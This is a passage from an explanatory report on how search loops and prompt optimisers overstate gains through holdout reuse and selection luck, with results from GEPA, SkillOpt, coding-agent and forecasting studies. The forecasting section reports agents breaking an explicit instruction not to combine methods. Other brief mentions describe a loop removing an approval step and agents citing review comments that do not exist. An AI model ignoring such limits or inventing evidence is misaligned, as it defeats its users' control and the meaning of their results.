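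A loop can report a false gain even when nobody intends to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 variables of pure noise and a random yes-or-no label. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in 10,000 training records, then used a holdout of another 10,000 to confirm that each correlation had the same sign and a reasonable size. A simple model that combined the 500 most strongly correlated variables that passed this check scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout score was too high because the analyst had also used the holdout to choose the variables. An agent takes a similar risk when it merges the rules from its ten best-scoring prompts and tests the result on the same emails it used to score those prompts.

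### The reusable holdout

One remedy is to let the agent consult a holdout many times but restrict what it learns from each answer. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout, which in the terms of a loop works as follows:

```
for each candidate, while budget > 0:
    a = score on the search data
    b = score on the holdout
    if |a − b| < threshold + random noise:
        report a
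    else:
        report b + random noise
        budget = budget − 1
```

If a candidate does about equally well on the search and holdout sets, the agent gets back the search score, which it could already compute, and learns only that the holdout score is close. If the candidate has overfitted, the agent gets the holdout score with noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. The noise makes it hard to infer anything about individual holdout examples. This technique comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data.

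Thresholdout has a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, every score it reports before its budget runs out is within a chosen error of the candidate's true score, however the agent picks its candidates. The number of examples needed grows with the budget, but only logarithmically with the number of candidates. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

However, the theorem behind this guarantee requires about 55 million holdout examples for 100 candidates, a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment used a threshold of 4 points and 10,000 holdout records. Those settings would not suit the shop, because if a prompt is right 75% of the time, its scores on two sets of 100 emails will differ by more than 4 points about half the time by chance. Candidates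 that had not overfitted would therefore quickly exhaust the budget.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler remedy for leaderboards, which needs only one set of hidden labels:

```
best = lowest possible score
for each candidate:
    score = result on the hidden labels
    if score > best + margin:
        best = score, rounded to the nearest margin
    report best
```

A contestant who fails to beat the previous best by the margin sees the old score again and learns almost nothing. This blocks the voting attack, which depends on small differences in score between mediocre lists. If the margin is 5 points, the reported score can rise at most about 20 times, which also limits how much the contestant can learn.

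The Ladder guarantees that the reported best score stays close to the best candidate's true score, whatever the contestant's strategy and however many attempts they make. After k attempts, the error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). A practical variant recalculates the margin, s/√n, for each comparison. When Blum and Hardt used this variant to rerun a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, the top ten changed by only a few places.

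A margin also helps an ordinary loop. In the example where each edit changes the results on 4 emails, a rule that requires a gain of more than 2 points keeps only the edits that gain 4 points, which reduces the false gain after ten trials from 7.5 points to 2.5. Autoresearch has part of this protection because it keeps only improvements, but it has no margin, and its agent sees the score of every discarded trial.

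Later work found several weaknesses in the Ladder:

- **It needs a lot of data.** *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that an error of 1 point requires about a million examples. By the same cube-root rule, 100 examples allow an error of about 22 points.
- **A contestant can start again.** The same paper notes that a new account for each submission defeats the Ladder, because each account starts with no previous best. Restarting a loop on the same search data has a similar effect.
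- **It reveals the improvements.** In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), an attacker tries one variable at a time and keeps whichever caused the last jump in the score. The outcome had been scrambled, yet all ten variables that the attacker kept matched it by chance. A loop that keeps each edit that raises the score does much the same thing.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) found that random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralises a stronger version of the voting attack. The standard deviation is 3 points with 10,000 examples but 30 points with 100, enough to hide any improvement the shop could hope for.

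### Why heavy reuse did little harm on Kaggle and ImageNet

Public benchmarks have held up well, although these results suggest they should have become useless years ago. The largest study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their score on the public part throughout the contest, and the private part decides the winner, so the two parts act as search data and holdout.

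The four most popular contests scored by accuracy each received between about 5,900 and 35,000 submissions, and their public and private scores stayed close. The gap was about 1 point even among the top 10% of submissions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found in newer data that public and private scores generally move together, though the gap was large in some contests.

Five of the 34 accuracy contests in the 2019 study had large gaps. One had not split its data at random. The other four had small test sets; one had a public set of 90 examples, and another used recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues did not attribute these gaps to overfitting from test-set reuse, partly because the gaps were smaller among the very best submissions. They suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples. Their study therefore gives little evidence about small test sets, though its evidence about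 large ones is strong.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined the same question on two image collections that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy was lower on the new sets than on the originals, by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet (1,000 classes of photograph) and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small image).

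Overfitting probably didn't cause this drop. Newer models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test images, so overfitting should have made their scores fall furthest. Instead, each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. An early CIFAR-10 model fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best one fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new images.

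### Do the same reasons protect an agent's loop?

The large test set explains much of this, and a small loop doesn't have one. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculates that ImageNet's 50,000 test images can measure about 257,000 models to within 1 point each, with 95% probability, if nobody chooses the models by looking at earlier scores. By the selection-luck formula, if 1,000 equally good models differ from one another as much as real ImageNet models do, the luckiest will lead the average by about 0.4 points on 50,000 images and about 9 points on 100 images.

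Similarity between models also protects against false gains. Mania and colleagues found that pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas independent mistakes would give 62%. Models from an automated search on CIFAR-10 matched on about 97.5%. This should carry over to agents, since Gençay's strategies were also highly correlated. A small test is still unsafe, because the best of 100 equally good candidates that match on 97.5% of cases will beat their average by about 2.8 points on 100 examples.

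The false gain also tends to be smaller when each question has more possible answers. A wrong guess on a yes-or-no question reveals the answer, but a wrong guess on a question with 1,000 possible answers rules out only one. Feldman and colleagues built the strongest attack they could on ImageNet and gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. With the same ratio of submissions to examples, the voting attack gains about 10 points on yes-or-no labels. This may limit the false gain for an agent that writes open-ended answers, but not for one that sorts emails into two groups or predicts whether a price will rise.

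Another explanation is that people exploit past scores less thoroughly than the worst-case theory allows. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) proves better guarantees for analysts whose use of past results is limited in certain ways, and shows that some standard optimisation methods meet those limits. Blum and Hardt add that an analyst who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the last best one is in effect following the Ladder. Of the explanations, this one is the least reassuring for an agent's loop, because an agent can reread the full log before every edit, study the cases it got wrong and write a rule for each one. Kaggle contestants also have a reason not to chase the public score, since they know a private one will decide the prize.

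A loop can easily reuse a small test set as heavily as contestants reuse a large one. *MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes a loop that scored about 5,000 configurations of a video-safety classifier on the same 592 videos. The loop also used those videos to diagnose errors, choose the winner and decide when to stop. The original hand-written rules made 28 errors, and the loop's fifth version made 13. Four more versions, with about 3,300 more configurations, reduced the errors only to 12. The metric still rose from 97.8% to 98.5% over those four versions, because it weights missed unsafe videos more heavily than false alarms, and the loop had removed four misses while adding three false alarms.

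A difference of a few videos after thousands of trials could easily be luck. Kim and Park left each type of video out of training in turn, tested the classifier on it, and found no gap, but those videos had already guided the search. They warn about this risk and recommend a separate test set for final results. Without new videos, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 28 errors to 12 is real.

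## Can a loop write better prompts and agent instructions?

A loop can write a better prompt, but its scores usually overstate the improvement. When researchers in several 2026 studies tested the winning prompts on a holdout, some gains held up, many shrank, and a few turned into losses. There is less evidence that loops can improve the standing instructions of coding agents.

### How GEPA works

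Many of these studies used GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name. GEPA leaves the model's weights alone and rewrites its prompts. The user supplies a starting prompt, some example tasks, a scoring function and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA splits the examples into training tasks, whose failures it studies, and validation tasks, which it uses to compare prompts. It then repeats five steps:

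1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. Run it on a few training tasks and save the traces, which include the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the evaluator's comments.
3. Show the traces and scores to a second language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the system has several prompts, rewrite only one.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks, and drop it if the score doesn't improve.
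5. Otherwise, score it on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.

When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks.

Some earlier optimisers gave the rewriting model only past prompts and their scores. GEPA also gives it text that explains each score, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the requirements an answer missed.

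GEPA also differs from autoresearch in how it picks the next prompt to edit. Suppose the shop from earlier has three prompts for sorting emails and tests them on four validation emails:

| Prompt | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

A loop that always edits the prompt with the best overall score would build on A and drop C, although only C sorts email 4 correctly. GEPA instead lists the best prompts for each email. It drops B, because A does at least as well on every email and better on one. A is then the best on three emails and C on one, so GEPA edits A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. GEPA can therefore keep a rule that helps with one unusual kind of email long enough for it to become part of a better prompt.

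In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs. It also gained 13% overall, against 5.6% for MIPROv2, then the leading prompt optimiser. These tests used small models and short starting prompts. One starting prompt was just an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary, and GEPA expanded it into a long guide to finding the missing facts.

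### How SkillOpt differs

SkillOpt improves a single document, a skill file that the model reads before each task, much as autoresearch improves a single code file. It doesn't keep a pool of candidates. As Giummarra and colleagues describe it, in each round an optimiser model reviews a batch of successes and failures and proposes a few additions, deletions or replacements. SkillOpt scores the edited file on a separate set of selection examples and keeps it only if it beats the best score so far. It also records rejected edits so that the optimiser model is less likely to propose them again.

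SkillOpt's developers call the selection examples held out, but they are search data, like the validation text in autoresearch.

### A winning prompt full of memorised answers

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (October 2026), Lumer, Sen and colleagues used GEPA on an agent that searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. A report scored zero if its answer was wrong. Otherwise, it scored higher if the cited pages existed, were relevant and supported the claims. GEPA had 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, and the holdout had 500. No topic appeared in more than one set, so a fact memorised from a training task would not answer a holdout question.

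GEPA produced six new versions in 240 runs. The best one raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, but the holdout score rose only from 0.702 to 0.781. The holdout gain of 0.079 is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. Even so, 147 of the 500 tasks got worse, while 287 improved. Lumer and colleagues repeated the whole search twice:

| Search | Gain on search data | Gain on holdout | Transfer |
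|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 76% |

Selection luck probably explains most of the shortfall, which averaged 0.106 across the three searches. Scores on individual tasks varied so much that, by the selection-luck formula, the best of six equally good prompts would appear to gain about 0.08 on 24 tasks.

Memorisation does not seem to explain the winning prompt's gain, although nearly half the prompt's words belonged to lists of training questions with their answers and sources. The lists could not have helped much on the validation tasks, which covered other topics, and they did not help even on the questions they contained. On the 24 training tasks, the prompt gained 0.090, about the same as on the holdout, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%. The agent already found most of the answers by searching, so the lists had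 little to add. Memorised answers could matter more on a task where the agent often fails.

The evaluator's comments seem to have mattered more. They named specific faults, such as a citation whose page did not support the claim. When Lumer and colleagues replaced these comments with a single number, the average gain on 120 holdout tasks fell from 0.075 to −0.021. With the single number, one search found no improvement, and the other found a prompt that scored higher in the loop but lower on the holdout. Two searches per average is thin evidence, but the result is plausible because a low number doesn't show the rewriting model which citation to fix. Scoring each answer three times reduced the variation between searches, but the holdout gain was 0.059, no better than with scoring once.

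### Two models and two benchmarks

Giummarra and colleagues compared GEPA and SkillOpt on two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, both of which reason before they answer. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs, and its score measures how closely the words of the answer match a reference. Every search started from a one-line prompt. These are the scores on 250 holdout problems in mathematics and 500 holdout questions from HotpotQA:

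| Test | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, DeepSeek | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| Mathematics, Qwen | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.797 |

GEPA clearly helped in mathematics, where both gains remain statistically significant after correcting for testing eight results. Nothing beat the one-line prompt on HotpotQA. With Qwen, GEPA tried other prompts but returned the starting one unchanged.

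For the DeepSeek searches, the researchers also simulated the gain that the best candidate would show if no candidate were really better. All figures are in points:

| Search | Gain in the loop | Median gain from luck | Gain that luck exceeds 5% of the time | Change on holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, mathematics | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
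| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |

(The GEPA rows use the combined score for correctness, format and completed calls that GEPA was optimising, so the holdout gain in mathematics differs from the 5.6 points in the previous table.)

GEPA and SkillOpt each reported a gain of 6.0 points in their mathematics searches, but only GEPA's was larger than luck would usually produce. GEPA compared three candidates on 100 problems, while SkillOpt tested 20 edits on 50. Nobody could have told from the loop's own score that GEPA's gain was real and SkillOpt's was not.

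The largest reversal came from SkillOpt with Qwen. On 100 HotpotQA selection examples, the score rose 15.6 points, from 0.620 to 0.776, but it fell 3.2 points on the holdout. Selection luck probably does not explain all of this. The starting score of 0.620 was about 20 points below the one-line prompt's 0.822 on the holdout, and two random samples of this size should not differ by that much. Something about the search runs may have lowered the starting score, and the accepted edit may have fixed only that. The size of the loss is uncertain, because an earlier run of the same procedure produced a different skill file that lost only 0.3 points.

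### Answers fixed and answers broken

A prompt can raise the average score and still break answers that used to be right. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted both kinds of change. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, on five benchmarks. In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the search data and 5.2 points on the test data, a transfer of 66%. Four of the results show how much the averages can hide:

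| Task | Model | Test cases | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing private details from requests | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 |
| Following rules about the output | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 |
| Multiple-choice questions in six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 |
| Classifying evidence as hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 |

On the multiple-choice questions, 31 answers changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, a net gain of eight. Some of these 54 changes would have happened anyway, because the models' answers varied even when Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt. But a company that relies on the old prompt's correct answers may care more about the 23 new errors than about the net gain.

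Mitra and Mahmud also tested the effect of leaking the holdout. Accuracy on the test examples reached 95.3% when the feedback included them, compared with 73.4% when it didn't.

A small search set can also fail to separate a helpful prompt from a harmful one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used a simplified form of GEPA to rewrite the prompts of three model judges that decide together whether evidence supports a claim. Two versions of the panel each got 16 of 24 search examples right. On 120 new examples, one scored 5.8 points higher than the original panel and the other 2.5 points lower. The better version also gained 5.0 points on another 120 examples, though Ji calls the result exploratory because the panel's accuracy varied by about 3 points between identical runs.

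### Does an optimised prompt work on another model?

If a prompt contains generally useful advice, it should also help models other than the one it was written for. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested this on chess puzzles. They ran six optimisers, including GEPA, on eight models, with 559 puzzles for the search and 559 for the test. Every search began with a one-sentence prompt asking for the best move.

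Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, from 26.3% to 33.9% of puzzles solved, with SIMBA, an optimiser that adds worked examples and short rules. GPT-5.6 Luna started at 31.7%, and no optimiser raised its average. GEPA raised the average for six models, though usually by 2 points or less. Lesort and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, but 14 of the 47 results were significant at the 5% level, while chance would produce only two or three.

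Lesort and colleagues then gave the best prompt from each of seven models to the other models. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and did not change in two. The prompt written for Jev 1.13 helped all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, while the one written for Flash Lite hurt five of the seven. Jev picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing an answer, so advice about format could not have improved its score. That may be why its prompt transferred well, though one prompt is not enough to establish this. They also chose the prompts by their scores on the same test puzzles, which probably inflates the gains somewhat.

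Better puzzle scores did not clearly lead to better play. When three of the improved models played up to ten moves against Stockfish, a strong chess program, from ten starting positions, the average quality of their moves did not improve significantly. The puzzle score therefore had metric error as a measure of playing strength.

### Are hand-written prompts better?

In the study by Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA beat the hand-written prompt in mathematics by 3.6 points with each model. On HotpotQA, the hand-written prompt scored 2.1 and 2.4 points below the one-line prompt, so extra instructions from a person can lower scores too. Writing a prompt by hand is faster, though. On the researchers' Apple computers, each GEPA search took 6 to 14 hours and each SkillOpt search took 15 to 41 hours.

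In *MAGE*, a small study by Prateek Singh (2026), hand-written prompts did much better than those GEPA produced. On hard arithmetic problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.4% with a plain starting prompt, 70.0% with a hand-written prompt for solving problems in steps, and 34.0% with GEPA's prompts. Singh attributes GEPA's low score to overfitting on only 30 training problems.

This result deserves little weight. The test had only 50 problems, and Singh wrote his own version of GEPA instead of using the published one. The starting accuracy is also unclear, because the paper gives 62.4% on the test problems but elsewhere puts it at about 33%. If the lower figure is right, GEPA did almost no harm. On a set of logic problems, Singh's GEPA prompts and the starting prompt both scored 79.2%. The study is a good reason to test the starting prompt and a simple hand-written one on the same holdout as the winning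 prompt, but it does not show that GEPA usually halves accuracy.

Lumer and colleagues tried to estimate how much of GEPA's gain a person could get by writing down a few rules. The useful rules in their winning prompt were to put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. They deleted the memorised answers from the prompt and tested the remaining rules on 100 holdout tasks. The rules gained 0.047, or 57% of the full prompt's 0.083, though with so few tasks the true gain could be zero.

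Lumer and colleagues call this a hand-written baseline, but GEPA had already found the rules. The baseline therefore shows that a person could have written the rules, but not that anyone would have thought of them without GEPA. A fairer comparison would give a prompt writer the same failed examples and a few hours to work on them.

### Which mistakes can a new prompt fix?

These results test the common explanation that loops help most when the starting prompt is weak or the answers have the wrong format.

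Some of the clearest gains come from getting the model to finish its answers and put them in the accepted format. Giummarra and colleagues checked every mathematics problem on which GEPA changed DeepSeek's result. GEPA's prompt fixed 18 answers and broke four. In 12 of the 18, DeepSeek had originally used up its output limit without giving an answer. In the other six, it had the right answer in a form that the evaluator rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. The researchers found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty mathematics, but the change still helps a user who needs finished answers in a fixed format.

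The useful rewrite of Ji's panel worked similarly. It fixed seven answers, all on examples where the original panel had declined to decide. Another 49 of the 120 examples stayed wrong under every prompt Ji tried. In Mitra and Mahmud's study, too, the largest gains came from removing private details and following rules about the output, which depend more on behaviour than on knowledge.

Chess fits the explanation less well. The best prompts for Flash Lite contained worked examples and chess advice but no separate formatting instructions. Muse Spark gave the most illegal or unreadable moves at the start, 9% of the total, and no optimiser improved it significantly.

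The quality of the starting prompt also explains only part of the pattern. In a pilot with a carefully written HotpotQA prompt, GEPA returned the original after almost ten hours and SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its proposed edits, which fits the idea that good prompts leave little to improve. But the one-line HotpotQA prompt did not improve either, because both models already answered well with it. Lumer's agent did improve, even though it started with more than 1,000 words of instructions.

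A better predictor is whether the model often makes a mistake that an instruction could prevent. Singh's phone assistant is an extreme case. A very small model was supposed to call a taxi-booking tool, but it did so for only one of 20 transport requests and set an alarm for most of the others. After two rounds of rewriting, it chose the right tool about 95% of the time, though Singh reports no separate holdout. Reading 20 or 30 failures before starting a search is a quick way to look for such mistakes, and it may reveal the missing instruction and make the search unnecessary.

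### Instructions for coding agents

Loops can also edit a coding agent's instructions and tools. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists prompts, memory, tools, control logic and sometimes the agent's own source code among the parts that such systems change. Software suits this approach because tests can score the results automatically. But the score reflects only what the tests cover, as Langfuse found when its loop removed a skill's approval step.

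*Admitted Is Not Effective* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2026) describes Tomar's study of a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that score well. Standard "textbook" changes recovered about 90% of the loop's gain. They also beat published self-improved agents on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The right comparison for coding agents is therefore with an agent that already has the standard improvements, because a loop that starts from a bare agent may get credit for rediscovering them.

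In the other study, Treude and Baltes let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, propose changes to its own setup after each session. Each change was meant to stop a particular unwanted action. In seven informative evaluations, two changes eliminated the action, one made it less frequent, and four did not reduce it.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran their own larger experiment, with a plan they registered in advance. Their agents planned, wrote, reviewed and corrected code for two Python projects. After every ten pull requests (proposed code changes), one agent suggested new rules based on the review comments, and a second agent decided whether to accept them. The second agent accepted 55 of 89 proposals and rejected eight because they cited comments that did not exist.

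The accepted rules had no measurable benefit. On new issues, the agents succeeded in 62 of 240 attempts with the original rules and 56 of 240 with the learned rules, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test could have missed a small benefit, because 103 of the 120 issues had the same outcome in all four attempts.

This loop had no score for its edits. The accepting agent checked whether the comments supported a rule, but not whether the rule improved the code. The loop also had little feedback to learn from, since the reviewer left an average of 0.45 comments per pull request. Most of the accepted rules were sensible general advice, and 65% of the rules left at the end were instructions to "verify" something.

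Even a good rule has no effect if the agent ignores it, so the researchers planted two simple rules to measure how often agents obeyed. The agents added the required comment to 65% of the files they changed, but wrote the required description for only 16% of the functions they changed. The rule files also kept growing because the loop never deleted a rule, and this can be expensive. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite an evaluation in which instruction files raised the cost of running coding agents by more than 20% on average without generally improving their success.

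They propose testing each new set of rules by rerunning past tasks with and without it. Using review comments as the score, they estimate that detecting a change of 0.2 comments per pull request would take about 225 paired reruns per set. Their loop proposed new rules after every ten pull requests, so testing the rules would take far more runs than the work that produced them.

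## Can a loop build better forecasting models?

A loop can build a better forecasting model, but tests on past data often exaggerate the gain. The strongest evidence is a Google system that forecast US hospital admissions through the winter of 2025–26, before anyone knew the outcomes, and matched or beat the government's combined forecast. An earlier test of the system on past data had shown an 11% gain, but nearly all of it came from figures that forecasters at the time didn't have. Loops that rewrite the prompts of language-model forecasters have achieved much less.

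### Scoring forecasts without using the future

A fair test forecasts each outcome using only what people knew beforehand. The usual method is rolling-origin evaluation, which steps through past dates in order:

```
for each date t in the test period:
    fit the model to the data available before t
    forecast the outcome at t
    record the error
```

Splitting the dates at random would let a model learn from 2015 to forecast 2012. Rolling-origin evaluation prevents that by using only earlier data for each forecast. A loop can still overfit to the test dates, because it selects candidates by their average error over all of them. The holdout therefore has to come after the dates used in the search.

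For quantities such as growth or sales, the usual metric is root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one miss of 4 points counts as much as 16 misses of 1 point.

Two metrics are common for the probability of a yes-or-no event:

```
Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²       (outcome = 1 if the event happened, 0 if not)
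log score   = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)
```

Lower is better on both. This is how they treat single forecasts:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

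Neither metric rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecaster who says 60% averages a Brier score of 0.24, while one who says 100% averages 0.40. They differ most on confident mistakes, because the log score has no upper limit. One event that a model called almost impossible can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. (Autoresearch's val_bpb is a log score, measured in bits per byte.)

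Economic data arrive slowly, so a test may contain only a few dozen dates. Suppose a new method lowers the average squared error by 10%, but the quarterly difference between its squared error and the old method's has a standard deviation of 50% of the old method's average. Over 36 quarters, the measured gain has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so a real gain of 10% is hard to distinguish from none. Errors in neighbouring quarters also tend to be similar, since a recession that surprises forecasters in one quarter often surprises them in the next. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring quarters, 36 quarters provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

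When a search tries many methods and keeps the best, that method's score is partly luck. With the same numbers, and assuming the quarters are independent, the best of 200 useless methods scored on 65 quarters would appear to lower the squared error by about 17%.

### Three searches for a better growth forecast

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adapts autoresearch to a problem of about this size. The European Central Bank (ECB) surveys professional forecasters about euro-area growth. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, wanted to combine the forecasts of 23 of them into one. A simple average is known to be hard to beat, because weights estimated from a short history can add more noise than information.

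In 2019, Diebold and Shin proposed peLASSO, which drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. Two settings control how strongly it does each. With the best settings chosen in hindsight, peLASSO had an RMSE of 1.400 percentage points, against 1.504 for the simple average, but there was no rule for choosing the settings in advance. Shin asked the agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, to find such a rule.

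Shin ran three separate searches, with 661 trials in total. Each began from the simple average and scored candidates on 65 quarters from 2000 to 2016. Only after the searches had ended did Shin assemble a holdout of 36 quarters, from 2017 to 2025. These are the errors relative to the simple average, where a number below 1 is an improvement:

| Method | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 | p-value on full holdout |
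|---|---|---|---|---|
| peLASSO, settings chosen in hindsight | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.960 | 0.191 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.240 |
| Run 1 (232 trials) | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 | 0.177 |
| Run 2 (228 trials) | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 | 0.127 |
| Run 3 (201 trials) | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 | 0.852 |

On the holdout, Runs 1 and 2 each kept about 39% of their gain and still beat the methods from the 2019 paper. Run 3 did worse than the simple average. Nobody could have predicted this from the search scores, because Run 3 had a better score than Run 1.

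### What the agents invented

Run 1 fitted a selection model many times with slightly different settings and kept the forecasters it chose more than 40% of the time. It then weighted them by how often they had been chosen and by their accuracy in the last two quarters. The accuracy weight used a 14th power, so a forecaster with a 10% larger error got about a quarter of the weight. If one forecaster dominated, the method used only that forecaster's prediction. Otherwise, it used a value slightly below the weighted median.

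Run 2 ranked the forecasters by their recent errors, giving the latest quarters the most weight. It used past data to decide how many of the best forecasters to keep and how far back to look, then took the median of their forecasts. Finally, it subtracted 80% of that median's most recent error. If the median had been 1 point too high last quarter, Run 2 lowered the new one by 0.8 points.

Run 3 stayed closest to peLASSO. It tested settings on later quarters within the available history and averaged the forecasts from all those that did nearly as well as the best. It then combined this average with the forecast from another weighting method, the egalitarian elastic net, using weights of 70% and 30%.

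Shin also tested simpler versions from each search, which show where the gains came from:

| Version | Search data | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 without repeated selection or accuracy weights | 0.924 | 1.004 |
| Run 1, final | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 without the bias correction | 0.869 | 0.990 |
| Run 2, final | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 without the blend | 0.869 | 1.020 |
| Run 3, final | 0.808 | 1.089 |

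The bias correction produced most of Run 2's gain in both periods. Shin attributes this to a lasting feature of the data, the tendency of the combined forecasts to stay too high or too low for several quarters. The target, growth over the past year, contributed to this pattern both before and after 2016. Figures for neighbouring quarters share three of their four quarters of growth, so a surprise in one carries over to the next.

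Run 3's blend had no such basis. It estimated weights for 23 forecasters from at most 20 quarters of data, so it could easily fit noise. The blend lowered the search error from 0.869 to 0.808 but raised the holdout error from 1.020 to 1.089, although the versions with and without it also differ in a few smaller settings.

Part of the correction's advantage may come from using later data. The evaluator supplies growth up to the previous quarter before each forecast, but the ECB's survey collects forecasts of growth roughly a year ahead. If Shin's data are those year-ahead forecasts, the correction uses growth figures published months after the experts replied. Someone combining the forecasts on the day of the survey would not have those figures, so for that purpose using them is leakage. The holdout has the same timing, so it would not reveal the problem.

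### Drift from the instructions

Shin instructed the agent to work on peLASSO's two settings and added, "Do not try to combine with other methods." Shin also suggested "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas. All three agents began with the settings and later broke the restriction. The evaluator could check which file an agent edited and which data the script received, but not whether the script still counted as peLASSO.

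The drift produced the useful methods. A version from Run 1 that did roughly what Shin had asked for, choosing peLASSO's settings by cross-validation, scored 0.964 on the search data and 1.027 on the holdout. A researcher who only wants accurate forecasts may welcome the drift, but the final score would mislead one who wants to know whether peLASSO can work in real time. The trial log records when each agent changed direction.

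### How strong is the evidence?

None of the holdout gains is statistically significant. Run 2's p-value of 0.127 means that a method no better than the simple average would do at least this well about 13% of the time. Shin warns that tests on so few correlated quarters have little power to detect a real gain, so the p-values don't show that the methods fail either.

The four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's squared error on the holdout. Without them, Run 2's gain was larger and its p-value was 0.108. Run 2 probably helps, but these results don't justify concluding that it cuts errors by 19%.

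Run 3's result is even less certain. Shin rebuilt the dataset with newly downloaded survey answers and revised growth figures, which differed from the old figures by only 0.08 points on average. Run 3's relative error on the holdout fell from 1.089 to 0.962, while the errors of Runs 1 and 2 hardly changed. A method this sensitive to small changes in old data is a poor choice even if its average error is acceptable.

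### Google's COVID-19 forecasts

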